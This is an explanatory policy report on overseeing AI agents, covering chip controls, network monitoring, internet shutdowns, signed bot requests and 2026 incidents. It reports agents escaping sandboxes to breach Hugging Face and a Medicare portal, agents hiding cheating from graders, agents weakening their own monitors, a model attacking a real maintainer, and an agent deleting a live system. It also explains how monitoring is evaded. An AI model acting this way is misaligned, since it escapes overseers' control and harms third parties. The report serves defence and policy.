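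A clause in the bill, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The clause would prevent Commerce from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but its wording would not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one. It is therefore narrower than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

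CAIS Action Fund has a strong reply to NVIDIA on the location check itself. The software could not slow the chip, stop it or read its work, and the chip's owner would control the software. The companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also quotes NVIDIA's remark that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

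There is still some reason to worry that location checks could lead to stronger controls. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a location check could be combined with a control that disables chips in prohibited places. Once every exported chip regularly proved its identity to a distant server, a government would already have the location check. The disabling control would need new software or hardware, which Commerce could not require under this bill.

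Industry groups object mainly on practical grounds. According to CAIS Action Fund, trade associations consider the technology untested and want years of further review, including validation "at a global deployment scale". They point out that many data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips could not answer a server's challenge. They also fear that tracking will make American chips less attractive to foreign buyers. The bill deals with disconnected data centres by allowing audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips. The demand for proof at global scale is harder to meet, because the system would have to be deployed first. Supporters reply to the concern about competitiveness that verification would let the United States sell to countries it might otherwise cut off for fear of smuggling. Both sides are guessing about how buyers will react,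 though the H20 affair is some evidence for the industry's view.

NVIDIA's view of feasibility seems to have been closer to that of the bill's supporters. Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, has said that NVIDIA privately told him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's 12 November 2026 summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This is one politician's account of a private conversation, but CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

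According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), NVIDIA announced later that month that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products for Commerce Department audits. The announcement came just before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about export controls.

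NVIDIA has kept the central promise of its 2025 statement, since this is not a kill switch. But that statement defended optional, user-controlled software, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers. NVIDIA has in effect accepted that a seller may require a chip's owner to prove where the chip is, though it still rejects a means of turning the chip off.

The bill is now close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. When members of Congress moved in July to include it with two other export-control measures, Beijing called all three a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026)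 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, shortly before a hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

Faisal describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of methods in the March text. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. Until the text is released, nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the clause on kill switches is still in it.

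## The case for the network

Someone who runs an open-weight model in a home-made harness, on chips that predate built-in controls, can avoid everything described so far. But their agent can't affect anything beyond its own machine until it sends something out, such as an order, an e-mail or a copy of itself. Supporters of the network layer want to watch for that traffic, because it crosses equipment that the agent's owner doesn't control.

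Many people already run models with fewer limits. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of open-weight models with altered safety behaviour. Users had downloaded these models 43.1 million times. The altered models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified ones.

Three parties could notice or stop such an agent: the organisation whose network it uses, the internet or hosting provider, and the website that receives its requests. Encryption largely determines what each can see.

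### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic is encrypted between the sender's computer and the website. The networks in between can still read the numerical addresses at both ends, which they need to deliver the data. They can also record when each connection starts, how long it lasts and how much data goes each way. They often also learn the website's name, because the computer looks it up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, before connecting. Newer protocols can hide the name.

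Encryption hides the page requested, the text, the passwords and the price on an order form. In the purchasing example, a network operator might still see repeated exchanges with a model provider, followed by a connection to the supplier. This pattern could suggest an agent.

Inferring activity from such patterns is called traffic analysis. An agent's owner can hinder it by sending all the agent's traffic through a virtual private network, which encrypts the traffic and relays it through another server. The internet provider then sees only the relay's address, the timing and the total volume.

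### The organisation's gateway

A company can route all outbound traffic through one gateway that blocks any destination not on an approved list. The list applies even to an agent that an employee has installed without telling anyone, whereas OpenShell constrains only the agents run inside it.

The gateway can also help find such agents. An administrator can list the addresses of the main model providers and look for machines that contact them without permission. For example, a payroll server that calls a model provider every few seconds at three in the morning is worth investigating. An administrator can recognize such traffic more easily than an internet provider can, because the company knows what each machine is supposed to do.

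Judging what an agent sends is harder, because the gateway has to decrypt the traffic. The company can install the necessary certificate on its own computers, but usually not on a visitor's laptop, and some programs don't accept it. An employee can also bypass the gateway by running an agent on a phone over the mobile network.

Decryption also exposes staff passwords and messages from outsiders, and the law on this is unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, told the US standards agency NIST that privacy and communications laws rarely forbid monitoring agents outright, but that companies can't predict how courts and regulators will classify it. US law treats intercepting a message in transit differently from reading a stored one, and an agent's traffic fits neither category well. European data protection law requires companies to secure their systems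 but also to limit the data they collect. ICLE argues that companies therefore monitor too little, especially small ones that can't afford the legal advice.

This is a good reason to start with the least revealing records. Destinations, login events and error codes are often enough to find an unapproved agent, and a company can reserve decryption for machines that handle its most sensitive work.

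### What internet and hosting providers can detect

Most homes have no managed gateway, but they have an internet provider. Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 14 experts to find out how well outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They found that this depends heavily on where the model runs.

If an agent runs on its owner's machine but calls a hosted model, it connects to the model provider at every reasoning step. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The most capable models need so much hardware that only a few companies can offer them widely, and any agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of those companies.

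Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an agent leaves almost no traces visible from outside if its model also runs on the owner's machine. The agent still visits websites, but it uses the same connection and often the same browser as its owner. Outsiders may notice it only through flaws in code it has published or complaints from people who have dealt with it.

Even the first finding is of limited use, because ordinary developers now send so much traffic to model providers that volume alone proves nothing. Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that outsiders can do this monitoring without privileged access, although only the networks that carry the traffic can see most of it. An owner can also avoid the well-known providers by running an open-weight model on a rented server. The director put the minimum for a highly capable system at eight to sixteen AI chips, which a company or a criminal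 group could easily obtain.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose an internet provider has a million customers, 100 of whom run a dangerous agent. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers. It would flag 90 dangerous agents and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

The experts disagreed about whether anyone could improve much on this. Some suggested looking for round-the-clock activity, a preference for certain cloud companies or misplaced emojis in automated status messages. A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both increasingly use the same devices and browsers. Another interviewee, with a background in security detection, recalled years of failed attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically,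 and said that hand-written patterns of known attacks had worked better.

The engineer advised treating agents like human intruders and looking for harmful behaviour. That is probably right for internet providers. If a machine tries 10,000 passwords in an hour, the provider can act without knowing whether a person or an AI is responsible.

Hosting firms are better placed to monitor and stop agents. They know who pays for each server, can see when a customer suddenly rents many more, and can disconnect any server. But the paying customer may be the victim, as when an agent breaks into a company's account and copies itself there. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting such copying as low from public information, but high if regulators could obtain the hosting firms' data.

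### From one blocked address to a national shutdown

Cutting a connection, like cutting power to a chip, requires no understanding of the agent, but it usually affects others who share the connection.

| What is cut off | Who can do it | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One account on a website | The website | Usually nobody |
| One internet address | The website or a network | Everyone who shares the address |
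| One rented server | The hosting firm | Users of anything else on that server |
| One customer's connection | The internet provider | The rest of the household or office |
| A model provider's addresses | A company, internet provider or government | Everyone on that network who uses the model |
| A whole country | A government, through its internet providers | Nearly everyone in the country |

The narrower cuts are easy to evade because a blocked agent can move to another address or server, especially if it has already copied itself. Wider cuts are harder to evade but do more damage to people who have nothing to do with the agent. Even a complete cut leaves the agent's program running, and the agent can keep working if its model is on the same machine.

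Governments already cut connections often, for reasons unrelated to AI. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than half of them in Myanmar and India. Its count includes regional cuts and the blocking of major platforms, and most of the shutdowns were not national. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, followed by protests, and some governments cut access during school exams and elections. Officials usually say they are protecting public safety, stopping false information or preventing cheating.

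National internet shutdowns are technically feasible where a government can give orders to a small number of providers. Egypt's government ordered one in January 2011, during mass protests, and most of the country was offline for about five days. A government that built a faster way to disconnect dangerous agents could also use it against protesters.

### RAND's assessment of a global shutdown

A national shutdown would not contain an agent that had copied itself to servers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might shut down the whole internet at short notice in such an emergency.

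The first targets routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But many of these networks are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

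The second targets DNS. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the directory. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes DNS the more manageable target, but many other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer describes DNS as a solution to a human problem, and an AI could do without the directory by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

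The third method is physical disconnection. More than 1,500 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and the private links of large technology companies would still work.

All three methods would contain the AI without removing it, so people would have to find and delete every copy without internet access. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. Vermeer concludes that the existing technical options are unlikely to work reliably, and recommends preventing such a crisis and planning coordinated responses with other countries.

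This is strong evidence against relying on a global kill switch, but it has little bearing on smaller cuts. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, and suggests that planning ahead could make rapid local and national responses possible. Responders would first have to know which machines to disconnect. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

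### Signed requests to websites

A website is in a better position to monitor and stop an agent than the networks between the two. It is one end of the encrypted connection, so it can read the whole request. It can also refuse one visitor without cutting off the rest. But it often has no reliable way to tell who sent the request.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts the share of web requests that come from machines at 57.4 per cent. Most bots identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces it with a cryptographic signature, which also makes it a practical form of the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describes the following process:

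1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the website or the full address requested, and it has an expiry time. The request also states where to find the public key.
3. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
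4. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own rules. It might admit the agent, limit how many requests it can make or block it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's key signed the request. It does not show that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the action. In the purchasing example, the supplier could confirm which service had sent the 5,000-euro order, but the signature would be equally valid on a 500-euro order. The basic signature does not cover the contents of the order form unless the operator adds a fingerprint of them.

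If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its published list but cannot alert websites that have saved a copy. Those websites may keep accepting forged requests until they next check the list.

### Who signs, and who doesn't

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in October 2025 (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). The group's charter set a target of April 2026 for sending the main specifications to the IETF's leadership for review (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*). The draft by Meunier and Major was still with the working group on 1 September, so the standard is behind schedule.

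Companies have started signing requests without waiting for it. The first signed agents listed in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* are OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced its support in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests in June. According to the marketing agency TechWyse, Google is introducing signatures gradually and advises websites to keep their older checks. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of the agent's requests around 12 October, but that few carry a signature so far.

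Companies that filter traffic differ in how they treat signed agents. Akamai lets each website decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block them. Amazon's web firewall automatically allows verified agents (AWS, 2025). This is convenient for websites, but it gives Amazon considerable influence, through its list of verified agents, over which agents get in.

A signature usually identifies the company behind an agent, not the individual user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a website sees only an intermediary acting for many people. If one of them uses a shared agent to test stolen credit cards, the website may have to block everyone who uses that agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a possible solution in which a scrambled user number lets a website act against one account behind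 a shared agent. A new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking its ideas on agent identity to the IETF.

The greater weakness is that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and they acknowledge that a blocked operator can start again at a new address. They also warn that a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since most requests have none. The working group's charter leaves out distinguishing unsigned bots from people. Signatures can therefore help a website recognise the ChatGPT agent, but not detect an unknown operator's agent that pretends to be a person.

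### Demanding identification without reading other traffic

Despite these gaps, signed requests are the best reply that supporters of network monitoring have to the privacy objection. To inspect what agents send, an internet provider would have to decrypt the traffic of all its customers, most of whom may not use agents. A bank or shop can ask agents to identify themselves by signing their requests, and it reads only what visitors send to it. A user who objects can choose a different bank or shop, which is much easier than switching internet providers.

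A site could also limit the demand to certain actions. For example, a supplier could let anyone, including unsigned agents, browse its catalogue and prices, but require a signature or a confirmed customer account for orders above a certain amount.

An agent working in a customer's own browser, already logged in, may still look exactly like the customer. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's approval, a receipt and a way to undo the result. If an order is ten times larger than usual, the supplier can ask the owner to confirm it through a separate channel, whether a person or an agent placed it. The agent must not be able to answer that request itself, as it might if it also controlled the owner's e-mail.

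Loosemore also wants agents to carry proof of what their users allow them to do, how much they may spend and until when. With that proof, the supplier in the purchasing example would have known about the owner's 500-euro limit. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide such permissions, so another standard would have to.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, worry that websites could use signatures to discriminate between individual bots. They propose that an independent body vet each bot and issue it an anonymous credential. A website could then check that the bot had passed and limit its number of requests without learning which bot it was. But the website could no longer block a particular bot or audit its behaviour, and some kinds of abuse would be harder to detect. An anonymous credential may be enough for reading public pages, but for large payments a website will probably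 want to know whose agent it is dealing with.

People may also have to prove more about themselves. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are working on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents. If many websites adopted it and turned away visitors without proof, the companies that issue and check the proofs could decide who can use much of the web. The IETF working group has promised to consider how its methods affect the web's openness and to avoid creating bottlenecks, but it can't control whom websites admit.

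## Which agents each layer reaches, and what the incidents of 2026 show

A website can demand a signature from agents that visit it, but it can't influence agents that go elsewhere. Every layer has a similar limit, which usually depends on who owns the equipment. Bollinger and colleagues sort agents by where the model reasons and where the agent acts, because this largely determines who holds the records. The table applies the same idea to four deployments. The first uses a hosted frontier model, which is one of the most capable models and runs only on a provider's servers. The last column lists whose help an outsider, such as a regulator or the police, would need to stop the agent.

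| Deployment | Who can observe it, and at which layer | Who can stop it | Whose cooperation an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent on a hosted frontier model | The provider and the company at the application layer; the company also at its operating system and gateway | The provider, by suspending the account; the company, at any layer it runs | The provider or the company |
| A company running an open-weight model on its own servers | The company, at every layer it has equipped; its internet provider sees only traffic patterns | The company; its internet provider, by cutting the whole connection | The company, or else its internet provider |
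| A criminal renting foreign computing power under a false name | The hosting firm sees payments, computing load and traffic; the victims see the requests that reach them | The hosting firm, by disconnecting the server; each victim, by blocking requests to itself | The hosting firm, and often a foreign government |
| A small model on a home computer | The owner; websites see the requests that reach them | The owner; the internet provider, by cutting off the household; each website, for itself | The owner, or else the internet provider |

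Only the agent on the hosted model has two parties that can each read its instructions and stop it. Even there, the records may be less complete than the table suggests. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off the logging of prompts and outputs. If the agent comes as part of a software product, the vendor sees its activity across all clients, while each client gets only a filtered report of the activity on its own account.

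A company that runs an open-weight model itself can have equally good records, but nobody else has a copy. If its staff ignore an alarm, no provider will raise a second one. A regulator would have to know the agent existed before asking for the logs.

The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 are a useful comparison for the criminal, although nobody has established where that attacker's computers were. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Police traced 28 internet addresses, but most only served to hide the attacker, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

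The more promising clue came from the application layer. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran an automated hacking tool mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used two other models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé, giving a university and a city in southern China. These details may well be false, because the birth date made the applicant 19 but the stated age was 26. If the attacker used any of these models through a company's servers, that company may also have a record of the prompts, but running a private copy of a model would leave no such record.

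On a home computer, the operating system can record everything the agent does, but only the owner can read the record. Other people are protected mainly by the defences of the websites the agent visits and by the more limited abilities of small models.

AI chips don't appear in the table because no chip control in general use would let an outsider stop an agent. Operating licences might one day reach the criminal's rented server, if the hosting firm had bought chips that required them, but they would not reach the home computer.

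### How much runs on open-weight models

A provider's monitoring covers only the agents that use its models, so its value depends on how many agents use other models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) examined part of this question in a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen reported on 20 November that such use is already widespread but hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

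Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out the three case studies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American service provider's machines. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash has put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, which it defines as at least 5,000 dollars in computing costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one that is embedded in a larger system would take up to six months.
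- Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The committees call these companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and are mainly concerned about dependence on China rather than the oversight of agents. But the Cursor case matters for oversight too, because a customer who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can't know who is able to monitor or withdraw it.

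Estimates of total use are rough. Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). But downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times and one download may serve a million customers. Requests are a better measure. Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web applications, in June 2026, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

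Open-weight models are sometimes still subject to outside control. The requests counted in the Vercel figure passed through a commercial platform, and Airbnb's models run on another company's machines. Such a host can cut an agent off and may be able to read its prompts, but it is not the model's developer and may have no monitoring designed for agents.

A host may also be dealing with a model that no longer refuses almost any harmful requests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' report, the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, originally refused about 95 per cent of the harmful requests in one assessment. Testers reduced this to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated 4,400 dollars. The US standards agency NIST considers the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far.

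*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve recommendations from the chairmen, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. These two measures would help an honest company find out what it is running but would do little about criminals, who have no reason to fill in the list. The AI Kill Switch Act would not close this gap either, since one of its authors has acknowledged that, as written, it does not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

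### The warnings before Hugging Face

The best-documented accidents of 2026 involved hosted frontier models, which should be the easiest to oversee. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, several layers failed, some after giving warnings.

The agents were taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in order to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides for customers' coding agents. The reviewer is a second model that checks risky tool requests before they run. OpenAI later tried the reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

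With those safeguards off and nobody monitoring the agents' reasoning, containment depended on the sandbox and the network boundary. The boundary did refuse one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and agents had already been reaching the internet through weaknesses in that service. After an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, events ran as follows:

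- On 27 June, a security tool reported network scanning inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff on call traced it to the hacking test and its message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the software service had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
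- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it on 16 July.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and blocked the hacking test altogether.

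The test ended 23 days after the first security alert. The tools worked on 27 June, but people judged the activity harmless. The alert of 19 July was partly luck, because it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to find out.

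Hugging Face, the target of the attack, noticed it within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes detecting and analysing the attack largely with its own AI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. This fits the expectation that a website can see what an agent does much more easily than who sent it.

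eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* reports that built-in safety restrictions hampered the models Hugging Face first used in its response. Stan adds that the company used a Chinese model in its investigation. Anyone who wants to limit open-weight models because criminals use them has to consider that defenders use them too.

Stopping the agents took longer than blocking the test. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model mainly responsible, and its close relatives, had ended, but on 29 July they shut down another version that was still running. OpenAI needed nine days to find all the models, even though a provider has more power than anyone else to stop its own models.

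One safeguard did work. Some of the models tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI examined changed the logs that its graders and monitors actually read. This is good evidence for keeping an agent's records where the agent can't edit them.

### Medicare, the missing monitors and the British test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that nobody had told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

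Neither the controls on the agent nor those on the portal prevented the breach. The portal's operators presumably did not notice it, since the government had to wait for someone to tell it. Detection at the receiving end is therefore much less dependable than the Hugging Face case suggests. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI systems, unlike many organisations that hold sensitive data. A victim that does not notice a breach has to rely on the agent's provider to find the evidence and disclose it.

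In two cases in October 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary repair and migration work, not during hacking tests. The failure was at the application layer, where the agents could change the connection between their work and the monitor. OpenAI discovered the removed connection on 6 October and described both cases publicly two weeks later.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in July while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

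Here the testers had left the network open, so the network layer could not contain the agent, and safety depended largely on the model's own judgement about whom to attack. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a model that can recognise harm in conversation may still cause it while working on a task. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of this reduction may not carry over to real work.

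Customers' agents would probably attack somebody less often than the Hugging Face and British cases suggest, because the testers had removed safeguards that customers normally have. The cases are better evidence about sandboxes and network boundaries, which have to contain the model in these tests because the purpose is to see what it does without its other restraints.

The cases are also a skewed sample because they come from a few companies and institutes that keep detailed logs and publish some of what they find. Bollinger and colleagues cite a broader count of 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or getting round safeguards, in more than 183,000 conversations shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. But that count depends on users noticing the behavior and posting it. An agent on a home computer could do the same things without appearing in any record,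 so the scarcity of reported accidents with self-run models is weak evidence that they are safe.

### When a second layer helps

OpenAI concludes from July that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. Suppose a check in the harness misses one harmful action in ten, and so does a check at the gateway. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same action only once in a hundred times. The general rule is:

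chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first has missed

The second check often misses a much larger share of the attacks that get past the first than people assume. If the harness misses one attack in ten, and the gateway misses half of those because disguised orders confuse both, the combined failure rate is one in twenty. If the gateway misses all of them, it adds nothing. Anthropic's monitor missed the same half of the simulated attacks in every trial, so running it ten times on every action would still have caught no more than half.

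Layers that look separate can share a weakness in several ways:

- They may depend on the same software. A sandbox and a monitor that both rely on the Linux kernel can fail together, and on 19 July agents did gain full control of one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw in its kernel.
- They may enforce the same mistaken rule. If the owner of the purchasing agent types 5,000 euros instead of 500, the harness and the gateway will both let the large order through.
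- They may answer to the same administrator. An agent with that person's login could turn off all of them.
- They may send their alarms to the same people. A fourth detector would not have helped on 27 June if the staff on call had dismissed its alert as well.

Permissions are a particularly common weak point. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked in December 2025 to fix a routine bug. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. They say the system worked as designed. Several layers that each check only whether an agent has permission would all have allowed the deletion. A check on the size of the change, or a person's approval before any deletion, could have stopped it.

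Persistent agents further weaken the argument for layers. In July, agents often worked through controls one at a time, although OpenAI writes that agents facing independent controls must get past all of them "simultaneously". Suppose two independent barriers each stop 99 attempts in 100. An agent that has to pass both in a single attempt will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can pass the first and then work on the second from there, it will need about 200.

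The July agents had this advantage because they left tools and logins for one another. On 19 July, agents in a separate test used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. The second barrier is therefore far more useful if someone notices the first breach and removes the intruder before it can continue, so the speed of the response matters at least as much as the number of layers.

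The most useful combinations use layers with different owners, information and software. The harness check and the card ceiling in the purchasing example are such a pair, because rewriting the harness doesn't affect the ceiling, which the bank enforces. By contrast, OpenAI is now putting one set of network controls in its research sandboxes and another in the surrounding infrastructure. That should contain a break-out better than a single boundary, but OpenAI configures both sets and decides how to respond to their alarms.

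The five layers the company in the purchasing example can install don't help against people who don't want to be overseen, because those people won't install them. Against a criminal, the remaining layers are the hosting firm and the victims' own defences.

### The privacy cost of each addition

How much another layer reduces privacy depends mainly on whether it lets someone read content they couldn't read before. A spending limit in the harness and a ceiling on a payment card reveal almost nothing new, because the owner and the bank already know the amounts. A runtime that blocks unlisted files and destinations needs only their names and addresses, though anyone who reads its log can still learn a good deal about what the user has been working on. A location check on a chip reveals where the equipment is but nothing about the data it processes.

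Monitoring by the model provider intrudes more on privacy, although the provider already receives the text. The intrusion is much greater when a company's gateway or a security processor decrypts traffic, because that lets another party read it, and it would be greatest if an internet provider decrypted all its customers' traffic. Every layer that stores the full text also creates another copy that could be stolen.

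This puts privacy in conflict with independence. A second monitor is most likely to catch what the first missed if another organisation runs it and can judge the content for itself, but then that organisation has to read the content. Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text in one place and giving the outer layers simple jobs that don't need it, such as enforcing a list of destinations or a spending cap.

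They can also share evidence selectively. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors, and the July investigation suggests that they may not need to share much. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two cases through a few matching details: two stolen credentials, the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an account at an outside company. Companies could exchange such details routinely without showing one another their customers' messages.

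## What happened when the law built wiretapping into telephone networks

A monitor that can read or stop every agent on a network would be valuable to anyone who broke into it. The longest record of what happens to this kind of system comes from telephone networks, because many governments have required carriers to build in "lawful intercept", which lets authorised officials copy communications from the network.

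### What the 1994 law requires

In the United States, the requirement comes from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Police had long tapped phones by attaching equipment to a suspect's line. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, and Congress wanted to preserve what officers could already do. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* list four things a carrier's network must be able to do when officials have a court order or other legal authority:

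- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without picking up anyone else's
- isolate the information that identifies each call, such as the numbers involved
- deliver both in a form that officials can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and keeping the interception secret

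CALEA does not let officials dictate the design of equipment. Carriers don't have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless they supplied the encryption and hold the key. The law was milder in this respect than the Clipper chip, which officials were promoting at the time.

The mandate later grew without a new vote in Congress. CALEA exempts "information services", which seemed to leave out the internet. In 2004, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, proposed covering broadband providers, and it adopted the rule in 2005 under a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. The Justice Department Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) notes that the definitions of "information services" and "telecommunications carrier" had been much disputed. The digital-rights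 group EFF (2024) recalls warning at the time that making networks easy to wiretap would also expose their users to thieves.

### From the court to the switch

The details vary by country and manufacturer. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, describe the process on the Ericsson switches that many carriers used:

1. An investigator obtains a warrant from a court and presents it to the carrier.
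2. An employee of the carrier enters the number in a management program.
3. The program tells the switch, the computer that connects calls, to tap that number.
4. Whenever the tapped phone is in a call, the switch makes a second copy of the conversation and sends it to a line used by the police.

The management program keeps a list of requested taps, and the switch keeps a list of active ones. An auditor can compare the two lists to find active taps with no matching request, which are probably illegal.

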